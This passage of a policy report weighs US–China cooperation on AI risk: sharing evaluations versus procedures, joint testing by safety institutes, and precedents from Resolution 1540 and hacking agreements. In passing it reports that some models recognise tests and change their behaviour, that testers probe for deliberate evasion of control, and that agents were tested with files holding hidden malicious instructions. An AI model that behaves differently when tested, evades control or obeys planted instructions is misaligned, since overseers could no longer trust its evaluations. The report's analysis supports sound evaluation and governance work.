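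| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They rate well because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own products.

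Verification research studies how to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. The parties can limit checks to facts they have agreed to disclose, as the Open Skies Treaty did by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre could still learn about its security, and a partner who helped design the checking system could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems openly and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

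Infrastructure includes testing software and shared computing clusters, and the risks of sharing it vary considerably. General-purpose testing software reveals very little. Someone could use a cluster built for safety research to train a dangerous model, though sharing the cluster would make that easier to notice.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Joint work on whether models produce false or biased content is fairly harmless. Joint work on tests for weapons or hacking skills is riskier, because these tests contain specialist knowledge and depend on techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

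Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, though they do not advise governments to avoid the other two. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and none of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution. The Chinese government might view foreign inspectors in its data centres much more negatively than the ratings suggest.

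They also leave the benefits of cooperation for later research, which makes the ranking less useful to a negotiator. An exchange can be very safe because nobody learns anything new from it. To prevent misuse, each country would want to know whether the other's models can help an attacker, and finding that out requires the more sensitive kind of evaluation.

### What 44 documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see how each country presents its priorities to a domestic audience.

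Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, using a scheme adapted from Georgetown University. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and discussed their disagreements. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

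The Chinese and American documents are not very alike. Companies wrote 13 of the Chinese documents but only three of the American ones. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they had labelled the passages.

They found strong overlap on telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies and experts. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, model evaluations, outside audits and several other topics. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, and controls on data and computing power. The two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality and consultation, and less about the dangers that advocates of narrow cooperation prioritize.

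Some of the moderate overlap looks smaller on closer inspection. For instance, testers in both countries ask models about hazardous chemicals, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, treated the topic as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents were more concerned with uplift, meaning how much a model would help someone cause harm. A model could pass a test of forbidden content by refusing blunt questions and still help a patient user who asked innocent-looking ones. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but dropped the reference from a later draft.

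The two countries' registration rules also differ in what they cover. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while China's filing system covers services that could mobilise the public. Documents from both countries mention AI-written malware or autonomous attacks, but the American ones also list the risk of improving the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern", a category that includes China. American companies promised outside audits as an independent check, but an Alibaba white paper presents them as an option for developers that cannot do the testing themselves.

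The wish to prevent theft of model weights appears in both American government documents and Chinese company reports and standards, and it is probably the most useful overlap for an agreement about non-state actors. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend official talks on testing models for abilities that matter to national security, with a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They also recommend separate technical talks on commercial product safety, and would leave newer ideas, such as thresholds based on computing power, to unofficial dialogues.

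This puts one of the riskier areas identified by Bucknall and colleagues at the top of the official agenda. The two recommendations are compatible if the governments discuss which abilities to test for and what result should cause alarm, but keep the tests themselves private.

### Sharing a hacking test, or only its procedure

Suppose an American laboratory has a test of whether a model can break into an electricity company. The test has 50 tasks on a simulated network, each with a planted flaw, a worked solution and a program that scores the attempt. The laboratory has also found the instructions and software tools that make a model perform best.

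A Chinese laboratory that received all this would learn which weaknesses American engineers consider realistic and, if the simulation copied a real company, details of that company's network. The worked solutions are attack instructions. The tasks could serve as training exercises for a hacking model, and the scoring program would show whether each new version was better than the last.

The performance techniques might be the most valuable part, because they could work on other models too. Bucknall and colleagues cite the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. This instruction is useful to testers, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some models.

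Sharing the test could also make it unreliable. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI safety institute, warns that published test questions can end up in a later model's training data. A high score then no longer shows how the model would handle a new problem.

The laboratory could instead describe only its procedure: the skills it tests, how it builds and checks the tasks, how many attempts a model gets, how it scores them and what result would trigger extra safeguards. A Chinese laboratory could then build its own version. It would learn what the Americans worry about and perhaps what they have overlooked, but would receive no flaws or solutions. The American laboratory would have to describe its performance techniques only in general terms.

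For sensitive tests, ISED recommends a similar approach, in which evaluators would explain, perhaps using invented examples, how they made and validated a dataset, but share its contents only with carefully vetted recipients who need them. For biological tests, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise allows evaluators to publish the research question but puts private datasets and specific model vulnerabilities in its most restricted tier.

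Sharing even a bare testing procedure can clear up serious misunderstandings. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. One laboratory could therefore report 10 per cent and another 65 per cent for the same model. If they agreed on the number of attempts, they would remove the discrepancy without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

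The procedure cannot show whether two tests are equally hard. A laboratory that wanted its model to look safe could write extremely difficult tasks or make little effort to bring out the model's full ability. If an American model solved 25 of 50 American tasks and a Chinese model solved 10 of 50 Chinese ones, nobody could tell from the scores which was better at hacking. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private. These might eventually let one laboratory run its test on another's model without revealing the questions, if both trusted the equipment.

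### What the studies leave open

A government can express concern about a danger without being willing to pay to prevent it. As in the earlier example of two AI suppliers, its choice depends on what safeguards cost and how much harm they avert, and comparing documents cannot show either figure for Washington or Beijing. Regulations are better evidence than white papers because companies have to spend money to comply with them. Chinese developers of certain services must file security assessments with the internet regulator, but the government requires this largely to control public opinion. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves say that common ground does not necessarily show where dialogue would be most valuable.

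Both studies also came out before the models of 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported in the *Singapore Consensus* that new models had abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The two governments probably face greater shared dangers than they did in 2024, but they also have more to lose from a leak, because a technique that improves a model's hacking matters much more when the model is already a good hacker.

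Some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a procedure that worked in 2025 may give false reassurance today. The United States and China could usefully exchange ways of dealing with this. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two countries share approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, including the ability to evade control deliberately.

The *Singapore Consensus* takes up the argument of Bucknall and colleagues and goes further on evaluations, listing some of them as areas of mutual interest, along with verification and risk-management standards. It also suggests that competitors share their definitions of unacceptable risk. Its contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the idea has some support among specialists in both countries. However, none of the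 contributors could commit a government, and the document is not independent confirmation of the argument because Bucknall, Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also calls for the two countries to exchange testing protocols and red-teaming methods (ways of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) for a short list of dangers. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a Chinese expert's similar call for technical exchanges on evaluation and for joint or parallel exercises. It also describes a proposal for shared evaluation tools and testing platforms in a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's internet regulator. Shared platforms would give each side more confidence in the other's results, but they fall in the area that Bucknall and colleagues rated riskiest.

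### Joint testing without China

National AI safety institutes already test models together, but China has not taken part. Their network dates from 2024 and consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the network left China out at the start. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

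The network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

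In the tests on fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models tasks such as finding a fake passport or reading a file that contained hidden malicious instructions. The tools were simulated to prevent real harm. Human reviewers and two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. The institutes drew most of the tasks from public datasets, and they mainly aimed to improve testing methods rather than compare models. So even among friendly governments, the exercise was largely limited to sharing procedures.

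Seah and colleagues included Mandarin among the nine languages tested, but China was not a named participant, and nor was the United States, although it belonged to the network. Outsiders can download and study Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's help, but they cannot examine a Chinese company's unreleased models or check how it monitors its own service.

If China joined the network, other members could still withhold some information from it. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network* (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with their partners, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. A smaller exercise might be easier to arrange. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test with South Korea of whether agents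 leak sensitive data during routine tasks. An American and Chinese team could begin with a similar commercial problem, though it would learn little about terrorists or hackers.

It is also unclear which institutions would do the work. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that China's AI safety institute mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* describes how, on both sides, the people who know how to test models are often not the officials with authority. That would complicate the two governments' May 2026 plan to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (reported in TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats*, 2026).

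Chinese testers can already read the network's first guidance on good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. But tests of a model's hacking ability may become harder to discuss, because the American executive order of June 2026 began setting up a classified process for them. Officials would then need permission even to describe the procedure.

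## Security Council Resolution 1540 and the effort to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists

In 2004, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. This was a more forceful measure than an exchange of test procedures, which does not require either government to act on the results. The resolution is the closest precedent for an agreement about AI and non-state actors, because it restricts terrorists and smugglers without limiting the arsenals of the governments that drafted it. The British diplomat MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, called it the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind.

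### The gap in the treaties

*Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) traces the resolution to concerns about terrorism and the spread of these weapons. Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001 had made terrorism an urgent concern. Concern about the spread of weapons grew after October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. The parts came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, who had also supplied Iran and North Korea. Khan relied on private firms and middlemen in several countries. A company in Malaysia made many of the centrifuge parts, and Malaysia then had no general law controlling such exports.

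The existing treaties offered little protection against private suppliers. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst explain that these treaties focused on the conduct of states and bound only those that had joined. India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons.

The United States and Britain discussed the first drafts between themselves, then brought in China, France and Russia. Early versions would have authorised states to stop suspect ships by force, but the drafters removed that passage at the request of China and others. After this change, China accepted wide duties for every government, including its own, and all fifteen members of the Council voted for the final text.

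### What every state must do

The resolution imposes three duties. A state must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain, make, move or use these weapons or the missiles and other unmanned systems that deliver them. It must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from doing any of this, or from helping or financing it. It must also control the relevant materials, equipment and technology by accounting for them, guarding them, policing its borders and regulating exports, with penalties for breaking the export rules.

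The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this includes ordinary companies, such as one that transports chemical weapons without a permit. The third duty is broader still, because it also covers material held by governments.

Resolution 1540 bound all UN members without requiring them to sign or ratify it. The Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council make binding decisions once it has identified a threat to peace. States agree to carry out such decisions when they join the UN. The Council normally uses this power in response to a particular crisis. It had used it to set general rules only once before, against terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

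Several governments disliked the Council's fifteen members making law for all 191 states then in the UN. India asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that the reference to Chapter VII might later be used to justify force, and Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. The Council held an open meeting where more than thirty non-members commented on the draft, but the text changed very little afterwards.

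The resolution leaves each government to decide much of what its duties require. It calls for "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, and it encourages states to draw up lists of controlled goods without supplying one. Pakistan had argued that lists written by closed export-control groups could not bind states outside those groups. States could accept the duties more easily because they were vague, though this also makes a breach harder to prove.

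### A committee without penalties

A committee of all fifteen Council members tracks how states carry out the resolution. States send it reports, and its experts help it record each country's laws and controls in a standard table. The committee also passes on requests for help, trains national contact officials and publishes guidance, including a voluntary 2025 guide to export controls. It cannot fine anyone or impose sanctions. If a state refuses to cooperate, the committee can only report the refusal to the Council, though doing so does draw public attention to it.

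The committee works by consensus, so any member can block it. In UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, a British official says the 2025 work programme went through six revisions without agreement. The 2026 programme needed only one draft, partly because the British avoided subjects members might disagree on. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), from an organisation that follows the Council's work, reported in March that the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts. The United States wanted the experts to have more freedom, while Russia insisted that the committee direct them strictly. The United States also complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

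Yet the Council, which created the committee for two years, has kept renewing it, most recently to November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2024). It approved that renewal unanimously in November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia and the West still agreed that terrorists should not have these weapons, though they agreed on very little else.

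### The record after 22 years

The number of states falls as the steps become more demanding.

| Step taken | States | Share of the UN's 193 members |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sent the committee a first report | 185 | 96% |
| Named a national contact official | 157 | 81% |
| Put forward national priorities or an action plan | 48 | 25% |

The first figure comes from a November 2025 statement by the committee's chair, which the UN published, and the last comes from *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, the UN's summary of an earlier briefing. The Council had asked states for first reports by October 2004, but eight had still not filed one.

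The reports show only what governments say they have done, and some are old. Liberia last submitted one in 2013. According to UNODA, just six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have passed export control laws, more than two decades after Khan's Malaysian supplier showed why they were needed.

In 2016, after an earlier review, the Council asked states to pay more attention to enforcement, the financing of weapons, the security of materials, and controls on exports and goods in transit. The committee completed its latest comprehensive review in 2022. Its chair said in a briefing published by the UN that the review focused on how far member states had carried out the resolution. In 2023, the UAE Mission to the UN welcomed states' progress but called full implementation a long-term endeavour. Part of the difficulty is a lack of money and skill, and by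 2025 the committee had taken up 33 requests for help from 24 states. The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027.

It is hard to tell how much safer the resolution has made people. No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon, but none had done so before the resolution was adopted in 2004. Islamic State made and used sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon, in Syria and Iraq in the 2010s, in territory where no government could enforce its laws. The resolution depends on national police, customs officers and courts, so it can do little in places without them.

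### American and Russian work on the material itself

A law against nuclear terrorism offers little protection if uranium is poorly guarded. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind thousands of warheads and hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material, with underpaid guards and incomplete records. That year the US Congress began paying to dismantle the weapons and protect the material, through a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The programme helped to deactivate more than 7,500 warheads and to install fences, cameras and radiation detectors at Russian sites. Under a separate deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, and sold it to the United States as power-station fuel between 1993 and 2013.

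Both countries gained from this. Russia got money for work it could not then afford, and the United States reduced the chance of a theft. But as its finances recovered, Russia became less willing to admit Americans to sensitive sites. In 2012 it announced that it would not renew the main agreement, and a narrower one took its place. Relations broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and at the end of that year Russia told the United States that it would stop accepting most American help in guarding its nuclear material. In 2016 it suspended an agreement that required each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. A wider partnership against nuclear terrorism, which the two countries founded in 2006, paused its work in 2022.

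Joint work at the sites stopped even though the danger of theft remained, so a shared danger was not enough to keep the work going. The results that lasted needed no further cooperation. American power stations had already burned the diluted uranium, and the fences stayed up. The same would probably be true of AI. Two countries that quarreled could immediately stop exchanging reports about attackers, but any software they had helped each other repair would stay repaired.

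President Obama tried to widen the effort through four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016. Leaders made voluntary pledges, alone or in small groups, and reported on their progress at the next summit. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012. The summits also helped bring a stronger convention on guarding nuclear material into force in 2016, eleven years after states had agreed on the text. But they concentrated on civilian stocks, while more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material was in military hands, and Russia did not attend the last summit.

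China and the United States also cooperated in this field, opening a nuclear security training centre in Beijing in 2016. The following year they helped Ghana convert a Chinese-built research reactor to a safer fuel and send about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium back to China. The job was small and had a clear end, and neither government had to reveal anything about its weapons.

### Counting uranium and counting models

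The operator of a nuclear plant can discover a theft by keeping accounts of its nuclear material. Suppose a plant begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150. It should then hold 1,050. If the staff measure everything and find 1,040, they have to explain the missing 10, which may be a measurement error or a theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 as a rough guide to how much a first bomb might need, so even imperfect accounts can give a useful warning.

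If a thief copies a frontier model, the developer still has all the weights, so an inventory would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief can give away any number of copies and still keep one, and a government that recovers one copy cannot know how many others exist.

In the Brookings essays, Zheng attributes the nuclear regime's success to control of materials, duties on states and a strong consensus against nuclear terrorism, and doubts that the regime can be copied for AI. The doubt is well founded for control of materials, which depends on their scarcity. Duties and norms don't depend on scarcity in the same way, although governments will find them harder to enforce without it.

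Biological weapons, which Resolution 1540 also covers, are a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. A thief could take a pathogen sample too small for anyone to notice and grow more from it. Governments therefore rely less on weighing the stock and more on licensing laboratories, vetting staff and controlling who receives samples. A developer could protect unreleased model weights in much the same way. The comparison fails after a theft, because using a pathogen still requires a laboratory and skilled people, while anyone with suitable computers can run a stolen model.

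### What an AI resolution could borrow

Resolution 1540's duty on states to police their own firms would transfer most easily to AI. A government can require developers to guard unreleased model weights, test for dangerous abilities and check who is asking for the least restricted versions, even if nobody can count copies of a model. The UN already takes an interest in such checks by companies. UNODA, its disarmament office, describes how the delivery company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, checks shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists. Companies that rent out AI chips could check their customers too, although a customer can hide behind a reseller.

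Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and training a frontier model requires large numbers of them. Some of the scholars reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* therefore treat the chip supply as the counterpart of fissile material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its IAEA inspections among the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. That system has the technical checks that Resolution 1540 lacks.

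A terrorist group would steal or download a model rather than train one, and running a model takes much less hardware than training it. This limits the value of data centre inspections against terrorists, though inspectors could learn a lot from them. Chip controls are better at keeping new suppliers from emerging than at stopping an attacker who already has a copy. They are also divisive, because the United States uses them against China, which is unlikely to help write them into international law. Critics say a "club" of advanced states could divide the world into haves and have-nots, as they accuse the nuclear regime of doing.

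Help for weaker states would carry over to an AI agreement, but few of them have a frontier developer to regulate, so they would have more use for help in repairing the software of hospitals and power companies and in investigating attacks. This would need funding, and the UN's disarmament office already describes growing competition for scarce funds. The office is seeking partners for several projects, including an AI tool to help national authorities recognise controlled goods.

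Resolution 1540 may already cover part of the problem. Its third duty extends to technology on a country's own control list that could be used to design or make the weapons. A government could therefore list the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities and require a license to export them. The Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025, though for wider reasons, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Another proposal is for the Council to widen the resolution to mention AI explicitly.

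### The case for and against

The main weakness of an AI agreement between two countries is that a supplier in a third country may face lax controls. A Security Council resolution under Chapter VII would address this because it would bind that country's government too, whether or not it wanted to join. The Council could also act quickly. It negotiated Resolution 1540 in several months, while a treaty can take years. The new duties would concern private misuse, so the major powers would not have to limit their own AI programmes or admit foreign inspectors. Even the American objection to global governance might be manageable, since each country would write its own rules.

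Supporters would not have to show that every state would comply, because the resolution would achieve much of its purpose if the few states with capable AI developers took it seriously and the others at least had laws under which to arrest attackers. The unanimous vote of 2022 also suggests that the permanent members can still act together on this kind of danger when relations among them are very bad.

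Opponents can answer that the 2004 resolution relied on treaties that already restricted the weapons, existing lists of controlled goods, and inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and that AI has no equivalents. No treaty defines a dangerous AI model, and any definition might be obsolete before most parliaments had acted on it. The eleven ASEAN members have passed six export control laws in 22 years, a very slow pace for a technology whose open-weight models trail the frontier by a year at most.

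Commercial interests would also make the drafting harder. No company sells nerve agents to the public, but AI companies sell to almost anyone, and some publish their weights to win users. If the resolution allowed these practices, attackers would keep their easiest route to the technology. Forbidding them would hurt some countries' companies much more than others', and governments would again argue about relative gains. *The Nuclear Analogy* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve an American lead. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

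The Security Council may be the wrong body for AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes UN members as divided over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. When four Council members issued a joint statement on AI in December 2025, they avoided taking a position on this. Security Council Report (2026), in a study of how the Council handles technological change, judged the Council "not yet wired for purpose". India's complaint about fifteen states legislating for everyone would also be more persuasive today, because most countries had already renounced nuclear weapons by 2004, whereas most now want more access to AI.

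Norway raised a deeper objection to the original resolution, arguing that the surest way to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists was to destroy the stockpiles. The equivalent for AI would be not to build the most dangerous models, but a resolution about non-state actors would leave that decision to the companies and governments that build them.

Together, these objections make a general AI resolution a poor prospect for now. They are weaker against a modest use of Resolution 1540 itself. States are already updating their records for the 2027 review, and they could voluntarily add what they require of AI developers whose models might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. This would need no new law, and governments could compare the answers even if the committee failed to agree on what to do with them. It would not address hacking, because the resolution covers only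 nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery.

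## The 2015 US–China pledge on commercial hacking and the UN cybercrime convention

Rival governments have already made two narrow agreements about hacking. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal business secrets online to help their own companies. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention that requires its members to outlaw hacking and help one another investigate it. The pledge applied to governments and the convention targets criminals, but many hackers are hard to assign to either group.

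### What Obama and Xi promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the summit, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business information, to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover theft for other purposes, or theft that a government neither conducted nor knowingly supported.

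The pledge left out most of what government hackers do. Each country could still spy on the other's officials and armed forces, steal personal records, or hide software in the other's power grid for use in a war. A government that merely ignored a freelance thief arguably complied too. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, point out that the pledge might not cover attacks on defence contractors or on makers of technology with military uses, since the thief's motive could have been national security.

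The United States gave up very little, because its officials had long said that they spied for security and not to help American firms. China had called that distinction hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American spying in 2013. China accepted the distinction under pressure. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Obama was about to impose sanctions on Chinese state companies and officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Xi sent a senior party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. The promise therefore resulted more from the threat of sanctions than from a danger that both countries feared.

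Other parts of the 2015 deal were closer to what Chan proposes for AI. The two governments agreed to answer requests for help against malicious hacking, investigate cybercrime from their own territory and collect electronic evidence for each other. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side responded, and a hotline would handle disputes over requests. The ministers met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced these meetings with a new dialogue, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed, so the AI incident channel of 2026 has a short-lived predecessor.

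### How much the hacking fell

Neither government could inspect the other's hackers, and the best public evidence came from private security companies. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found that they had broken into networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016, with 182 of those break-ins in the United States. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives FireEye's monthly figures, which fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016.

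The decline thus began more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's efforts to bring military hackers under central control and stop officials from using state resources for their own ends. Security companies had also exposed Chinese operations, and in May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets. FireEye concluded that the pledge was only one event in a change that had been under way for years.

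FireEye's figures are consistent with a somewhat larger effect. The monthly number of intrusions fell by about 30 in the 15 months before July 2015, or roughly two a month. At that rate, there would have been about 20 intrusions in May 2016, instead of fewer than five. The sanctions threat and the pledge may explain the difference. But victims often take months to discover an intrusion, so FireEye probably missed some of the latest ones, and it could see only the networks its own sources covered. Segal and Laskai also mention experts' warnings that Chinese hackers may have become harder to trace.

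Despite the pledge, 13 groups that FireEye tracked broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software could help a manufacturer or an air force, and FireEye said such thefts were hard to classify without knowing who eventually used the data. Anyone trying to verify the pledge would have had the same difficulty.

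### The return of commercial theft

In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage and private gain. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), accused China of violating the pledge. Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* reported his view that attempts at theft had surged again over the previous year. But according to Reuters, Joyce also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement.

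Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the thefts resumed. Beijing may already have been planning to move its spying from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. If so, it presented the reorganisation as a concession, and the lull lasted only until the move was complete. Alternatively, China may have kept its promise while good relations with Washington seemed worth having, then lost interest when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. They note that Chinese attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, increased in 2015 while those on American networks declined. This pattern fits a favour to Washington better than a general decision to hack less.

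The pledge does not cover the Chinese operations that now worry Washington most. Hackers in a campaign called Volt Typhoon have entered American energy, water and communications networks, where they could cause disruption in a war. Hackers in another campaign, Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone companies and may have exposed almost every American's phone data. The threat of sanctions had produced the 2015 pledge. In December 2025, however, the administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon because officials feared they would endanger a trade deal, according to a 2026 CSIS analysis of technological rivalry between the two countries.

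After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Trump said of Chinese hacking that "what they do, we do too". An agreement to stop state hacking looks very unlikely while both governments want to continue it.

### What the UN convention requires

The convention, whose text appears in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires members to create criminal offences under eleven headings. Several cover attacks on computers, such as entering a system without permission, intercepting private data, and damaging data or systems. Others cover forgery, online fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering.

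Members must also outlaw supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if the supplier intends someone to use it that way. This offence would rarely cover a company that releases a general-purpose AI model, but it would probably cover a criminal who retrained an open-weight model to break into banks and then sold access to it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) note in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the existing offences do not depend on a particular technology, so they already cover hacking with AI.

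Suppose that both Brazil and Malaysia had joined, the convention was in force, and Brazilian police traced an attack on a hospital to a server in Malaysia. The police could ask Malaysia's 24-hour contact point for urgent help. Malaysian authorities would need the legal power to make the server's owner preserve the data under a renewable order lasting up to 90 days. Brazil would meanwhile send a formal request explaining the investigation, the facts and the evidence it wanted. Malaysia would then search for the evidence under its own law and send it to Brazil.

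This duty to share evidence extends beyond the convention's own offences to electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. But a government may refuse if the act is not a crime in its own country, or if helping would probably harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It may also refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, among other reasons. It must explain any refusal.

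Under these exceptions, Norway could refuse to hand over a dissident's emails because doing so would offend its essential interests, and Russia could refuse to help catch a ransomware gang on the same ground. It would be hard to remove one kind of refusal without weakening the other.

### Who has joined

By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the convention but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). A signature alone does not oblige a government to share evidence. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have signed, as have Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. India and Norway signed in September 2026. The United States has not signed. After the October 2025 signing ceremony, its State Department said it was still reviewing the text, The Record reported.

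The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three rejected the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also exempted itself from the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they conflict with Islamic law and its own legislation and values. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia plans to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, also with reservations.

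The United States already belongs to the older Budapest Convention of 2001, which had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia never signed it and China has not joined, so the United States shares no general cybercrime treaty with the two countries whose help it most wants. Soon after the Hanoi ceremony, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime saw opportunities in the UN convention because it had attracted governments from opposing camps. It expected the 40 ratifications to come fairly quickly, but the convention has not yet reached that number.

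### The danger to critics and security researchers

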